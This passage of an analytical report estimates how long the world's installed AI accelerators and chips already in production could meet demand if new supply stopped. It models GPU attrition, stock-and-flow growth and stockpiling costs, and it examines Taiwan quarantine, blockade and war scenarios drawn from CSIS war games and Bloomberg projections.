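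The same disagreement has become a dispute about company profits. Kshirsagar notes that cloud companies depreciate their chips over five to six years. If Microsoft spent $40 billion a year on computing hardware, each year's purchases would add about $13 billion to its annual expenses if depreciated over three years, but only about $6.5 billion over six. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the largest technology companies of inflating their profits by depreciating hardware too slowly, and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that four to six years matched how long customers used their GPUs. The outcome matters to shareholders but would not change the number of working accelerators, because a company that wrote off its H100s after three years could keep using them.

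### Why a shortage would keep old chips running

Owners usually retire a working accelerator because a newer one could make better use of its electricity and space. According to figures Goedecke cites, a B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work, so an owner with a fixed power supply could get 2.5 times as much computing by replacing A100s with B100s.

If the owner couldn't buy B100s, the A100 would be worth running as long as it earned more than it cost to run. An A100 draws about 400 watts, or perhaps 800 watts with its share of cooling and other equipment. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $560 a year, or 6 cents an hour. Staff, space and repairs add to this cost, but an hour of computing would have to be worth very little before switching off the chip saved money.

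Operators also keep older GPUs during milder shortages. The GPU cloud company WhiteFiber attributes AWS's decision to keep its A100s to demand that exceeded supply. WhiteFiber benefits when customers believe GPUs last, but its explanation fits the shortage of new chips in 2026.

Retirements might not stop immediately. Chips already being made or shipped would keep arriving for some months, and some would go to sites with no spare power. Owners there would have good reason to switch off A100s to free up power for the new chips. This would raise both attrition and total computing capacity.

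### Parts, power and cooling in a long cutoff

Spare parts would probably become the main limit after that. If 3% of GPUs fail permanently in a year, 22% of eight-GPU servers and 89% of 72-GPU racks will have at least one dead GPU by the end of it. An operator that used only complete servers would lose far more than 3% of its capacity, unless it moved working GPUs out of some damaged servers to complete others. This is easier with separate modules than with products such as the GH200 on Delta, which combines a GPU and a CPU, so a fault in one can mean losing both.

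Accelerators also depend on storage, switches and cables. In the 32,000-GPU Meta job, network switches and cables caused 5.3% of interruptions and storage drives caused 4.4%. Network hardware seems fairly durable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites data from Alibaba in which about 0.05% of the switches that connect racks had a critical error or crash each month, or about 0.6% a year. Many of those switches presumably recovered. But switches also contain advanced chips, so a chip supply shock could make replacements scarce too.

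Power would limit the use of old accelerators mainly where electricity was expensive or where newer chips needed the same power. The temperature effect in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* suggests that operators could make the chips last longer by improving airflow or running them at lower power, though lower power would also slow them down. Heat also affects speed slightly. During the Llama 3 training run, throughput varied by 1–2% over the day as temperatures rose and fell.

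### A range for annual attrition

The records support a wide range of attrition rates for a cutoff in which owners postpone nearly all retirements.

| Case | Annual attrition | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | Accelerators fail slightly more often than Delta's staff replaced them, and operators can still get most repairs |
| Central | 3% | Permanent losses match the recent rate of GPU and memory faults at Meta, because some faults that vendors now repair become permanent |
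| High | 9% | Every GPU or memory fault at the Llama 3 rate becomes a permanent loss, or cooling is as poor as in the worst positions of Titan's bottom cage |

The central rate is a judgement. It is higher than the replacement rates on Delta, where the GPUs ran under less demanding conditions, and slightly lower than the rate of first failures on Titan, where the hardware had known defects and some GPUs probably returned to service after failing.

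A constant failure rate is a reasonable simplification for the first several years. Failures among Titan's best-cooled GPUs did not rise sharply between the third year and the sixth, and most of today's accelerators will not be six years old until the early 2030s. A serious defect in a widely used design could still push losses above 9%, especially if the fabs that would have made the replacements had stopped.

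## Stock-and-flow models: how long installed accelerators and chips in production could bridge a cutoff

If owners postponed retirement, permanent failures would probably remove about 3% of the world's accelerators a year, or 9% in a bad case. New production has been adding far more than that. In a stock-and-flow model, next year's stock equals the surviving part of this year's stock plus new output, which is zero in a total cutoff. Calculating the loss also requires the size of the stock when the cutoff begins and how much it would have grown otherwise.

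### How many accelerators the world has

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. The better-known figure of more than 15 million, from January 2026, is close to Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of September 2025, so it probably leaves out most fourth-quarter sales.

No public register of these chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates how many Nvidia has sold by dividing the company's AI hardware revenue by estimated prices. The results can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that the company had shipped four million Hopper GPUs and three million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents, so the model's total for the two generations is about 7% below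 Huang's.

The other estimates are rougher. The Amazon estimate in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts from two campuses with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, which the paper puts at around half of all Trainium2s. Its estimate of Huawei's 2025 output depends on a choice among analysts' figures, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. Errors in these estimates matter less than errors about Nvidia, because Nvidia shipped 65.5% of the computing power sold in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

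Voronoi's figures imply total sales of about 4.5 million H100e in that quarter. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued through 2026, the year's sales would total about 33 million H100e, and the cumulative total would reach 53 million by the end of December.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's packaging lines could handle roughly 100,000 CoWoS wafers a month in late 2026. At 15 B300s per wafer, that is 11 million H100e a quarter, the same as the projection for the fourth quarter. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 large sites accounted for about 12 million H100e in July, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a total of 44 million, compared with the 33 million projected for July, but the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

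The sales totals still include failed and retired chips, but this makes little difference because so much of the stock is new. Epoch AI's growth figures imply that the world had bought fewer than two million H100e by the end of 2023, so scrapping all of those chips would remove only 3–4% of the 2026 total.

Chips awaiting installation matter much more. Epoch AI calculates that if chips begin operating one quarter after their sale, 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and with a two-quarter lag, 12 million were. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. But the lag after sale may be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker receives the chips, before they reach a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes a lag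 of several months for OpenAI. With a one-quarter lag, about 42 million H100e would be running at the end of 2026 and 11 million would be sold but not yet running. With a two-quarter lag, the figures would be 33 million and 20 million. The calculations below use the one-quarter lag.

### How fast the stock has been growing

Published estimates of growth in AI computing capacity range from 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year, partly because they cover different periods. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The 3.3-fold average includes 2023, when quarterly sales were growing about sixfold a year. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and in November 2026 Epoch AI put the latest year's growth at 2.6-fold.

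The 2.5-fold figure describes quarterly sales. When sales grow at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate gradually approaches the same rate, so about 2.6-fold is a reasonable guess for the stock's growth in 2027. That could be too low, because Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in one quarter of 2026, to two million H100e, and Nvidia had only just begun to ship Rubin. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, which would make the guess too high, but they are not statistically significant.

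### A year without new accelerators

If deliveries stopped at the end of 2026 for exactly a year, 51 million of the 53 million H100e sold would still work when they resumed, assuming 3% attrition, or 48 million at 9%. On trend, the total would have reached 138 million, so the world would have 37% of its projected capacity, or 35% with the higher attrition.

Even if no accelerator failed, the stock would end the year at only 38% of trend. At 9% attrition, failures account for about 5 million H100e of the 90 million shortfall, and the other 85 million comes from chips that nobody made. At the older growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, a stock with no failures would end the year at 30% of trend.

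Running capacity would rise at first after a cutoff, because data centres could still install the 11 million H100e already sold. That would take the running total from 42 million to about 51 million by the end of the year. For months, users might notice only that expansion had stopped.

The table shows how the result changes with the two assumptions. Twofold growth is the low end of what Epoch AI expects if spending on AI keeps rising by about 70% a year, and 4.1-fold is the top of the interval for the longer trend.

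| Growth expected without the cutoff | No attrition | 3% attrition | 9% attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% | 49% | 46% |
| 2.6-fold | 38% | 37% | 35% |
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 29% | 28% |
| 4.1-fold | 24% | 24% | 22% |

Attrition changes the estimated loss from a one-year cutoff by at most five percentage points, while expected growth changes it by about 25. The large disagreements over how long GPUs last therefore have little effect on the estimate.

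The unit used to measure capacity matters more. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measures the capacity to run AI agents. If that capacity had been on course to grow 4.6× again, a one-year cutoff with 3% attrition would leave only 21% of the capacity expected without the cutoff.

After two years with no deliveries, the stock would be at 14% of the level it would have reached by growing 2.6-fold a year. That figure depends as much on the assumed growth as on the cutoff. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026 and sees no guarantee of rapid growth afterwards. If investors had been about to cut back anyway, the cutoff would have reduced capacity by less than the table suggests.

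The same equation applies to partial losses. If output fell by 30% for a year, the stock would still double but would end the year at 81% of trend.

Short cutoffs are harder to assess because much depends on whether factories keep expanding in the meantime. If chip deliveries stopped for three months and then resumed at the level they would have reached anyway, the stock at the end of the year would be 10% below trend. If the stoppage also froze construction and equipment deliveries, all later growth would be delayed by three months and the stock would be 21% below trend.

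### Chips already in production

The model so far has deliveries stopping on the first day. If fabs only stopped new wafer starts, chips already in production would keep coming out.

The pipeline is large relative to the stock because the industry is growing so fast. When a stock grows continuously at 3.3-fold a year, current output is ln 3.3, or about 1.2, times the stock per year. Four months of output at that rate would add 40% to the stock. At 2.6-fold growth, output is 0.96 times the stock per year, and four months would add 32%. Both percentages are slightly low because manufacturers start more wafers each week than the week before. Accounting for that raises the 32% to 38%.

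The table divides the pipeline at the end of 2026 by stage, using assumed times of 17 weeks in the fab, two weeks for testing and sawing, and eight weeks for packaging, assembly and final testing.

| Stage | Main location | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Data centres, mostly in the United States | 42 |
| Sold but not yet running | Server factories, warehouses and unfinished sites in many countries | 11 |
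| Packaging, assembly and final testing | Taiwan | 8 |
| Finished dies | Taiwan | 2 |
| Wafers in the fab | Taiwan, with some in Arizona | 23 |

About 34 million H100e would be in production, equal to 80% of everything running. How much of it reached customers would depend on the shock:

- If fabs stopped starting wafers but finished everything inside, and memory makers kept delivering HBM, all 34 million could arrive over the next six months or so. At 3% attrition, the stock would end the year at 61% of trend instead of 37%.
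- If an earthquake ruined the wafers in the fabs but spared the packaging plants, customers could expect 10 or 11 million.
- If nothing could leave Taiwan, none of the 34 million would arrive. Wafers from Arizona would be stranded too, for want of packaging. Buyers could also lose some of the 11 million already sold, since many server makers have plants there.

War or weather could therefore make a difference of 34 million H100e before a single installed accelerator failed.

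Nvidia had an estimated stock of roughly two million H100e in finished goods in January 2026, only about two months of its shipments at the time. This assumes that GPUs made up three-quarters of the $8.8 billion of finished goods in its accounts and that a B300 costs about $7,900 to make (Epoch AI's figure of $6,400 for a B200, plus the extra memory). Some of the stock was H200s meant for China, which Nvidia could presumably have sold elsewhere in an emergency.

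### How long the stock would meet different needs

Bridging time is how long the installed stock and pipeline can meet a stated need after new supply stops. It depends on four quantities:

*bridging time in years = ln(headroom) ÷ [ln(growth in need) − ln(efficiency gain) − ln(1 − attrition rate)]*

Headroom is the capacity available at the start divided by the capacity needed then. Growth in need and efficiency gain are yearly multiples, so a need that doubles every year has a growth of 2. If headroom is 1 and need grows faster than efficiency, the bridging time is zero. If efficiency gains outpace both attrition and growth in need, the stock never runs short.

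#### Keeping present services running

Current AI use is the easiest demand to meet. If it required all 42 million H100e now running, installing the 11 million already sold would bring capacity to 1.26 times what is needed. Capacity would then remain sufficient for 7.6 years at 3% annual attrition, or about two and a half years at 9%.

In a cutoff, companies could get more capacity from the accelerators they already have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research, including training. A company in that position could lose about half its accelerators and still serve all its customers if it stopped research. Data centres also have a little slack, since Epoch AI estimates that their power use averages 60–80% of capacity, with idle time and maintenance accounting for the rest.

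#### Meeting rising use

AI use has been growing much faster than the hardware's capacity to serve it. AI companies measure use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that both Google's token count and a worldwide estimate have grown about tenfold a year, while the hardware's capacity to produce tokens has grown 3.4-fold a year.

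To estimate that capacity, Epoch AI modelled how fast Nvidia's Blackwell racks could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. For each step, it calculated the time needed to do the arithmetic and the time needed to move the data, and used the longer one. It then fitted these calculations to 111 benchmark runs, which implied that the chips reach about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

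The number of tokens that installed chips can generate depends heavily on how much text each request contains. All the Blackwells sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's computing power, could generate 20 billion tokens a second in reply to requests of 8,000 tokens. They could generate only 500 million a second with requests of 128,000 tokens, which are common when agents work on large software projects.

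The Blackwells seem to have plenty of spare capacity for short requests. The worldwide estimate is about five billion tokens a second, mostly text that models read. If models wrote one token for every eight they read, they would write about 560 million a second. The Blackwells could write 36 times as many, and tenfold annual growth would take 19 months to use up that capacity. For long requests, they may have no spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's software engineers could demand between 200 million and four billion tokens a second if all who use AI daily did so as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The Blackwells could meet another five months of growth if demand were at the low end of that range, but would already fall far short if it were at the high end.

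Companies' behaviour in 2026 suggests that the most popular AI services have no spare computing capacity. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while use of its coding assistant surged. A lab in this position would have to take capacity from research. If that doubled the capacity available to customers, demand growing tenfold a year would use up the gain in less than four months.

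Software improvements would lengthen the bridging time a little. The number of tokens served has grown about three times as fast as the hardware, so companies must have served many of them with smaller or more efficient models, or with chips that had been idle. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, bridging time would rise from 3.6 months to 6.7. But cheaper tokens also attract new uses, which would offset some of the saving.

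#### Training the next frontier model

The world already has enough accelerators for the next frontier model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* projects that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents within two years, if the trend holds. That is 6% of the 42 million running at the end of 2026. But the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has 1.475 million, too few for that run, and the five best-equipped AI developers together used only about six million at the end of 2025.

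The computing power behind frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. After a cutoff, a lab could stay on that trend for a while by taking chips from smaller experiments, which used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, or by training for longer. If that doubled the capacity available for the main run, the lab would stay on trend for about five months. But the lab could easily have planned the run around chips that hadn't arrived, in which case its bridging time would be zero. Outside forecasts put OpenAI's data centre capacity at 5–6 GW at the end of 2026, and the company plans to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. At the start of 2027, about half of the capacity it expects to have by the end of that year would still have to be delivered.

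Labs have been getting four to five times the computing power each year. At that rate, they would outgrow a single cluster of every running accelerator in the world in less than two years, even if engineers could build one. Better algorithms wouldn't extend that time, because labs have been getting those improvements as well as the added computing power. A lab with fixed hardware would still make progress, but more slowly than before.

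#### The answers side by side

| Need | Headroom | Growth in need per year | 3% attrition | 9% attrition | 3% attrition with threefold efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present services | 1.26 | None | 7.6 years | 2.5 years | No limit |
| Rising use | 2 | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 3.5 months | 6.7 months |
| Frontier training on trend | 2 | 4.5-fold | 5.4 months | 5.2 months | 5.4 months |

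Some people say the installed stock would last for years, and others say AI would stall within months. Both may be right, because they have different needs in mind. Attrition matters only when the need is constant. If the need grows tenfold a year, tripling the attrition rate shortens the bridging time by a few days.

If use is rising, recovering the pipeline would help, but less than its size suggests. If all 34 million H100e arrived from Taiwan, along with the 11 million already sold, the second row's headroom would double to about 4 and its bridging time would increase from 3.6 to 7 months.

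### Why companies hold few spare accelerators

Storing finished accelerators to prepare for a cutoff would spare them some wear but otherwise add nothing to the world's computing capacity during the cutoff. Accelerators in data centres are already part of the reserve, because they would still be there when the cutoff began, and they would have earned money in the meantime.

Stockpiling accelerators would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earns $38,000 to $49,000 for each B300 in a rack system, or about $17,000 per H100e, so a stockpile of one million H100e would cost $17 billion. Amazon could build one of the same size with its own Trainium2 chips for about $6 billion. At those prices, three months of the world's output at the end of 2026 would cost $65 billion to $190 billion.

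Lost rent would add as much again. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when it used about 900,000 H100e on average. That is roughly $18,000 per H100e. Part of this pays for electricity, buildings and networking, but a company that left new accelerators in a warehouse for a year would still lose income equal to much of their purchase price.

Stored chips also lose value as newer chips improve. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a buyer who waited a year could get the same computing power for 23% less. The H100's price has fallen more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that it averaged about $30,700 in 2023 and $25,600 in 2025, a decline of 9% a year, though the 2025 figure includes the more expensive H200.

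A change in the law can wipe out the value of a stockpile much faster. AMD took an $800 million charge in 2025 after the United States blocked exports of the MI308, an accelerator it had designed for China. Nvidia had the same problem on a larger scale with H20s it could not sell.

Matching spare parts are the main exception, because a single one can return a whole server or rack to service. Replacing a year's failures at 3% attrition would take about 1.6 million H100e and cost around $27 billion at B300 prices, shared among operators.

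Storing dies would be far cheaper than storing finished accelerators. The 3 nm wafer area in a two-die accelerator costs about $950, so the logic for a million accelerators would cost about $1 billion, and bare dies need no racks or power. But dies are useful only with HBM and a working packaging line, so a stockpile would be of little help if Taiwan were cut off before Amkor's Arizona plant opens. Stockpiling would also have been easier in early 2025, when TSMC still had idle 3 nm capacity. Now that the lines are full, setting dies aside reduces the number of accelerators that can be made today.

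Huawei's case shows that stockpiled parts can sustain production after a cutoff. The company relied on TSMC for logic dies and on foreign suppliers for HBM until export controls tightened, yet its output rose from an estimated 180,000 H100e in 2024 to 530,000 in 2025 (You et al.). You et al. put the 2025 output at 800,000 chips, while the US Commerce Department put it at only 200,000. They suggest that the lower figure may count only chips made entirely in China. If so, about three-quarters of that year's accelerators contained imported parts, many of which were presumably bought before the rules changed.

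Huawei had advance warning, packaging lines outside Taiwan and a small volume to supply, with about 4% of world output in 2025. Samsung shipped seven million HBM stacks to China just before the December 2024 controls, which could have supplied Huawei for well over a year. At eight stacks per accelerator, world production in late 2026 would use that many in less than three weeks.

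## Taiwan scenarios and war games: quarantine, blockade and destroyed fabs

Factories hold roughly 34 million H100e of unfinished accelerators at the end of 2026, nearly all of it in Taiwan. China's actions in a crisis would determine how much of that reached customers and how soon anyone could make more. In a quarantine, its coast guard would inspect ships bound for Taiwan and stop some of them. In a blockade, its military would cut off traffic by force. In a war, the fighting could destroy the fabs.

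| | Quarantine | Blockade | Destroyed fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do fabs keep running? | Yes, unless gas deliveries fall short for weeks | For days or weeks, depending on who gets power | No |
| Can chips leave? | Yes, by air, unless China controls flights too | No, unless China tolerates an airlift | Only surviving finished stock, if transport resumes |
| Does fuel arrive? | Yes, with delays | Only if convoys get through | Makes no difference to output |
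| Do materials, parts and engineers arrive? | Mostly | Hardly any | Needed at replacement fabs elsewhere |
| When do new chips ship again? | Within days or weeks | Up to nine months or more after it ends | After about two years at best |
| World stock after a year, compared with trend | 0–1.5% lower | About 10% lower after a three-month stop in deliveries, 56–63% after twelve | 56–63% lower |

The last row uses the stock equation with 2.6-fold annual growth. The lower figure in the 56–63% range applies if a tenth of normal output continues outside Taiwan.

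### A quarantine

*How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two quarantine scenarios based on research, tabletop exercises and expert surveys. In the milder one, China announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" for every cargo ship and tanker. More than ten patrol vessels wait off Kaohsiung, the port that handled an estimated 57% of Taiwan's maritime trade in 2022. They search only one or two ships, most shipping companies file the paperwork, and China winds the operation down after about a week.

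The larger scenario covers the whole island and lasts more than two weeks. Chinese crews board at least one or two ships a day and impound several. Ships with Chinese approval can still dock, but many companies delay their shipments because they don't know how strictly China will enforce the rules.

CSIS did not estimate chip output. Neither scenario disrupts air traffic, and accelerators normally travel by air, so TSMC could keep exporting. Even if all deliveries stopped for two weeks and TSMC never made up the shortfall, the world's stock of accelerators would end the year about 1.4% below trend.

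China could aim a quarantine at chips more directly. CSIS notes in a shorter version of the study that China could control sea traffic, air traffic or both, and could single out particular goods. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, suggested that China might justify a quarantine by citing breaches of its laws on making or exporting chips. A ban on chip exports by air would hurt AI companies far more than either of the CSIS scenarios, and China could impose it without stopping food or fuel ships.

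Natural gas is the other weak point. Taiwan's largest LNG terminal is near Kaohsiung, and the law requires only 11 days of gas reserves. If half the usual tankers kept coming, those reserves would last 22 days, longer than the two-week quarantine CSIS describes. If every tanker company stayed away, they would run out after 11 days, before the quarantine ended.

In July 2026, Chinese coast guard and maritime safety ships expanded what Beijing called routine patrols east of Taiwan and simulated a blockade. Taiwan responded with an energy-crisis war game and live drills, according to TVBS's *紐時示警中共「準封鎖」！台灣天然氣僅撐11天 賴總統急兵推* (2026).

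### The CSIS blockade games

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 war games that CSIS ran on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan set in 2028. China had four possible levels of force, from boarding ships to a wider war. Taiwan and the United States also had four, from Taiwan defending only its nearby waters to American strikes on the Chinese mainland. In 21 games, CSIS fixed both sides' levels in advance to see what each combination would produce, and in the other five the players could escalate as they wished.

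Each turn covered a week. One set of models calculated which merchant ships were available, a second how many got through, and a third how their cargo affected Taiwan's economy and society. The fixed games ran for up to 20 weeks and the free games for five.

Natural gas ran out after about ten days in every scenario. Without new supplies, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20. Taiwan could defeat a blockade by China's coast guard and maritime militia, but Chinese submarines and mines sank 40% of incoming ships when the United States stayed out of the fighting. When American forces joined in, convoys usually kept Taiwan supplied, but with heavy losses. In one such game, the United States and Taiwan lost more than a hundred merchant ships. Electricity production fell to 35% of its peacetime level but recovered fully by week 20.

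Before the games, CSIS calculated that if no ships arrived, electricity production would drop to 20% of normal in week nine, when the coal ran out. That is enough only for emergency services, and Defense News (2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop. Even in the game in which electricity recovered, power shortages would probably have interrupted the fabs for weeks, since 35% of normal supply leaves little for industry after homes, hospitals and water pumps.

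War games test people's choices under assumed rules and don't measure output. The time until the gas runs out follows from the reserves and consumption that CSIS put into its model. Two of the five free games ended in general war, but that share isn't an estimate of the chance of war, because CSIS assumed from the start that China had chosen a blockade, that Taiwan would resist and that nobody would use nuclear weapons. Some of the numbers also vary between accounts. At the launch, the presenters counted 19 fixed games instead of 21 and said oil would run out in week 26 instead of after 20 weeks.

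The players' behaviour is more informative, because even teams that were reluctant to escalate answered each perceived escalation with one of their own. A quiet blockade lasting a full year therefore looks unlikely, since one side would probably break it, end it or turn it into a larger war well before then. A stoppage of weeks or months is more plausible than the twelve-month case, unless the fabs are slow to recover.

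### Gas reserves and power for the fabs

The reserve figures differ partly because some are legal minimums and others are actual holdings. Vigil Consilium's *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026) lists legal minimums of 11 days for gas (rising to 14 by 2027), about 30 days for coal and 90 for oil. Vigil Consilium is a little-known site, but its gas figure matches the one TVBS gives. Taiwan holds more coal than the law requires, which is consistent with the seven-week supply in the CSIS games. Gas matters most because it is Taiwan's largest source of electricity and the fuel with the smallest reserve.

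In July, Taiwan's economics ministry dismissed a warning from Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, that an energy cutoff in Taiwan could devastate the world economy (Focus Taiwan, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*, 2026). Taiwan did cope with the closure of Hormuz. *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September* (Liu, 2026) reported in June that the state oil company, CPC, expected no Qatari gas before early September, but tankers from other countries could still dock in Taiwan throughout the closure. A blockade would obstruct gas shipments from any country.

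Nuclear power would help because a reactor can run for more than a year on one load of fuel, but Taiwan has had no nuclear power since May 2025. On 28 November 2026, about 62% of voters supported ending the policy that had closed the reactors, according to preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the last plant to close could restart in two years. The vote doesn't guarantee a restart, because the cabinet has set conditions on safety, waste and public consent. The plant's two reactors have a combined capacity of about 1.9 GW. If they ran 90% of the time, they would generate about 15,000 GWh a year, or 60% of the electricity TSMC used in 2024.

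Until then, the government would have to decide how much of a shrinking supply to give the fabs. TSMC normally uses about 8% of Taiwan's electricity:

- If generation fell by half, TSMC's usual consumption would be 16% of what was left.
- If generation fell to 20% of normal, it would be 40%.

Researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, expect an energy quarantine or blockade to halve Taiwan's electricity generation within weeks. According to Fox News, they warn that Taiwan's leaders would then have to choose between hospitals and chipmakers. That choice would be painful but possible. Epoch AI expects Taiwan to put fabs ahead of other businesses, which is plausible with half the usual generation. It isn't plausible at 20%, because the fabs would be competing with emergency services for power.

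TSMC could save some power by running only its most valuable lines. But its power use would fall by a smaller share than its wafer output, because a fab uses much of its electricity to filter and cool its air whether or not the machines are busy.

### Chips could fly out, but fuel could not fly in

An airlift could easily carry the accelerators themselves. TSMC's packaging lines can finish about 1.5 million B300-sized packages a month. If each weighs one kilogram with packing, that is 50 tonnes a day, or one or two flights by a C-17, a large American military transport.

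Flying in the fuel needed to make the chips would be much harder. TSMC used about 68 GWh of electricity a day in 2024. If a ton of coal yields 2.4 MWh, the company would need around 28,500 tons a day, or 570 flights at the average load CSIS assumes. Cancian estimates that 860 flights a day could meet the basic needs of Taiwan's entire population but would require nearly all of America's strategic transport capacity. Aircraft can't practically deliver LNG.

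In *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, Lin, Hart and colleagues set out three blockade scenarios, and China closes the air as well as the sea in all of them. China also fires missiles at Taiwan in the one they consider most likely. Even in the milder two, Chinese hackers try to disable energy and transport systems, which would be worse for the fabs than planned rationing. China might, however, tolerate an airlift, as the Soviet Union did in Berlin in 1948 and 1949.

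If imports to Taiwan were cut off, chip packaging could stop before the electricity did. SK Hynix and Samsung send HBM to Taiwan mainly from South Korea, and Nvidia's stored HBM covered only about two weeks of its consumption in January 2026. Once that stock ran out, new logic dies would pile up unused.

TSMC would also struggle to finish the wafers already in its fabs. At 17 weeks per wafer, a fab that started no new ones could finish only 9% of its wafers in the 11 days before the gas ran out, and about 41% in the seven weeks before the coal ran out. TSMC would probably have to scrap much of the rest, because many steps have to follow one another within hours, before the exposed surfaces degrade.

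Companies might have little time to move finished chips abroad. ASPI's *Blockade* says that Chinese forces needed four days to encircle Taiwan in their 2022 exercises but less than 24 hours in 2024. Still, even a day's warning would be valuable, because one cargo plane could carry 100 tonnes of accelerators, or about 250,000 H100 equivalents.

### The Bloomberg scenarios applied to accelerators

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics modelled five scenarios for a crisis over Taiwan. It estimated that a year-long blockade would reduce world GDP by 5.3% in the first year, and that a year-long war between the United States and China would reduce it by 9.6%.

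The model uses Taiwan's share of chip production, which is 62% for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. Production of goods containing chips is assumed to fall in line with chip supply, so a blockade cuts output of advanced electronics by 60%. The war cuts it by 75% outside China, because disrupted shipping, export controls and the loss of Taiwanese materials and packaging also affect fabs elsewhere.

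These cuts understate how far the supply of AI accelerators would fall, because accelerators come almost entirely from TSMC. The 62% is an average over many products, including some that don't come from Taiwan, such as Intel's PC processors and some of Samsung's phone chips. Bloomberg estimates that Apple, which relies on TSMC for its phone processors, could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales.

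If accelerator output fell by 60% for a year, the world's stock of accelerators would end the year about 38% below trend, and a 90% fall would leave it 56% below. Bloomberg warns that a collapse in AI investment could make the financial damage larger than its GDP model implies. Such a collapse would also reduce demand for new accelerators.

### Making accelerators without Taiwan

Memory would be the easiest component to get, at least in a blockade. Micron would lose its Taiwanese plants, but SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM elsewhere. A wider war could make memory harder to get, since Bloomberg assumes it would damage South Korean and Japanese port capacity.

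Logic wafers would be much scarcer. TSMC's first Arizona fab can make the 4 nm wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it still depends on TSMC's engineers and suppliers in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel have leading-edge fabs in South Korea and the United States, but they can't make Rubin or the TPU v7 from the existing designs.

Packaging is the tightest limit. If Taiwan were cut off in late 2026, there would be almost nowhere to package the chips from a Blackwell wafer finished in Arizona. The largest independent packaging company, ASE, is Taiwanese. Intel packages chips outside Taiwan with EMIB, which joins dies through small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer, but a product designed for CoWoS would need a new package design to use it.

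The position could be much better by 2028, when Amkor's Arizona plant should be open and TSMC's second Arizona fab could be producing. If Arizona made 20,000 Blackwell wafers a month, at 21 accelerators per wafer, that would be enough for 420,000 accelerators a month, or 12.6 million H100e a year. This is 28% of the world's production rate at the end of 2026. Packaging them would take about 28,000 CoWoS-sized wafers a month, more than a quarter of TSMC's present capacity. If Amkor could handle only a third as many, accelerator output would be two-thirds lower because the remaining Arizona wafers could not be packaged.

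A tenth of normal output is a generous assumption for a crisis in 2027. Huawei made about 4% of the world's accelerator capacity in 2025 and would sell most of its output in China. Buyers elsewhere would depend on whatever Intel, Samsung and a few packaging plants could make from existing designs and stored parts.

### How a three-month blockade could become a year without chips

A three-month stop in deliveries would leave the stock only about 10% below trend after a year, but a three-month blockade could interrupt deliveries for much longer. Bloomberg Economics expects that idle fabs could take months to restart exports after a blockade. If restarting took three months and the fabs had lost their unfinished wafers, new wafers would take another five to seven months to become accelerators. The blockade would then interrupt normal deliveries for about a year.

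Customers would get some chips sooner, because about 10 million H100e of dies and partly finished packages could survive the shutdown and ship within weeks of the reopening. With these and a tenth of normal output from elsewhere, the stock would end the year about 49% below trend. Protecting the unfinished wafers could therefore save more computing power than shortening the blockade by a few weeks.

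In the first year, a twelve-month blockade would reduce the world's new computing capacity as much as the destruction of every Taiwanese fab, because Taiwan would deliver no new chips in either case. If the blockaded fabs needed nine months to restart and make new chips, then returned to their end-2026 pace, they would add about 10 million H100e in the second year and 40 million in the third, while destroyed fabs would add none. That difference of 50 million H100e is nearly as much as the world had bought in total by the end of 2026.

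### Whether the fabs would survive an invasion

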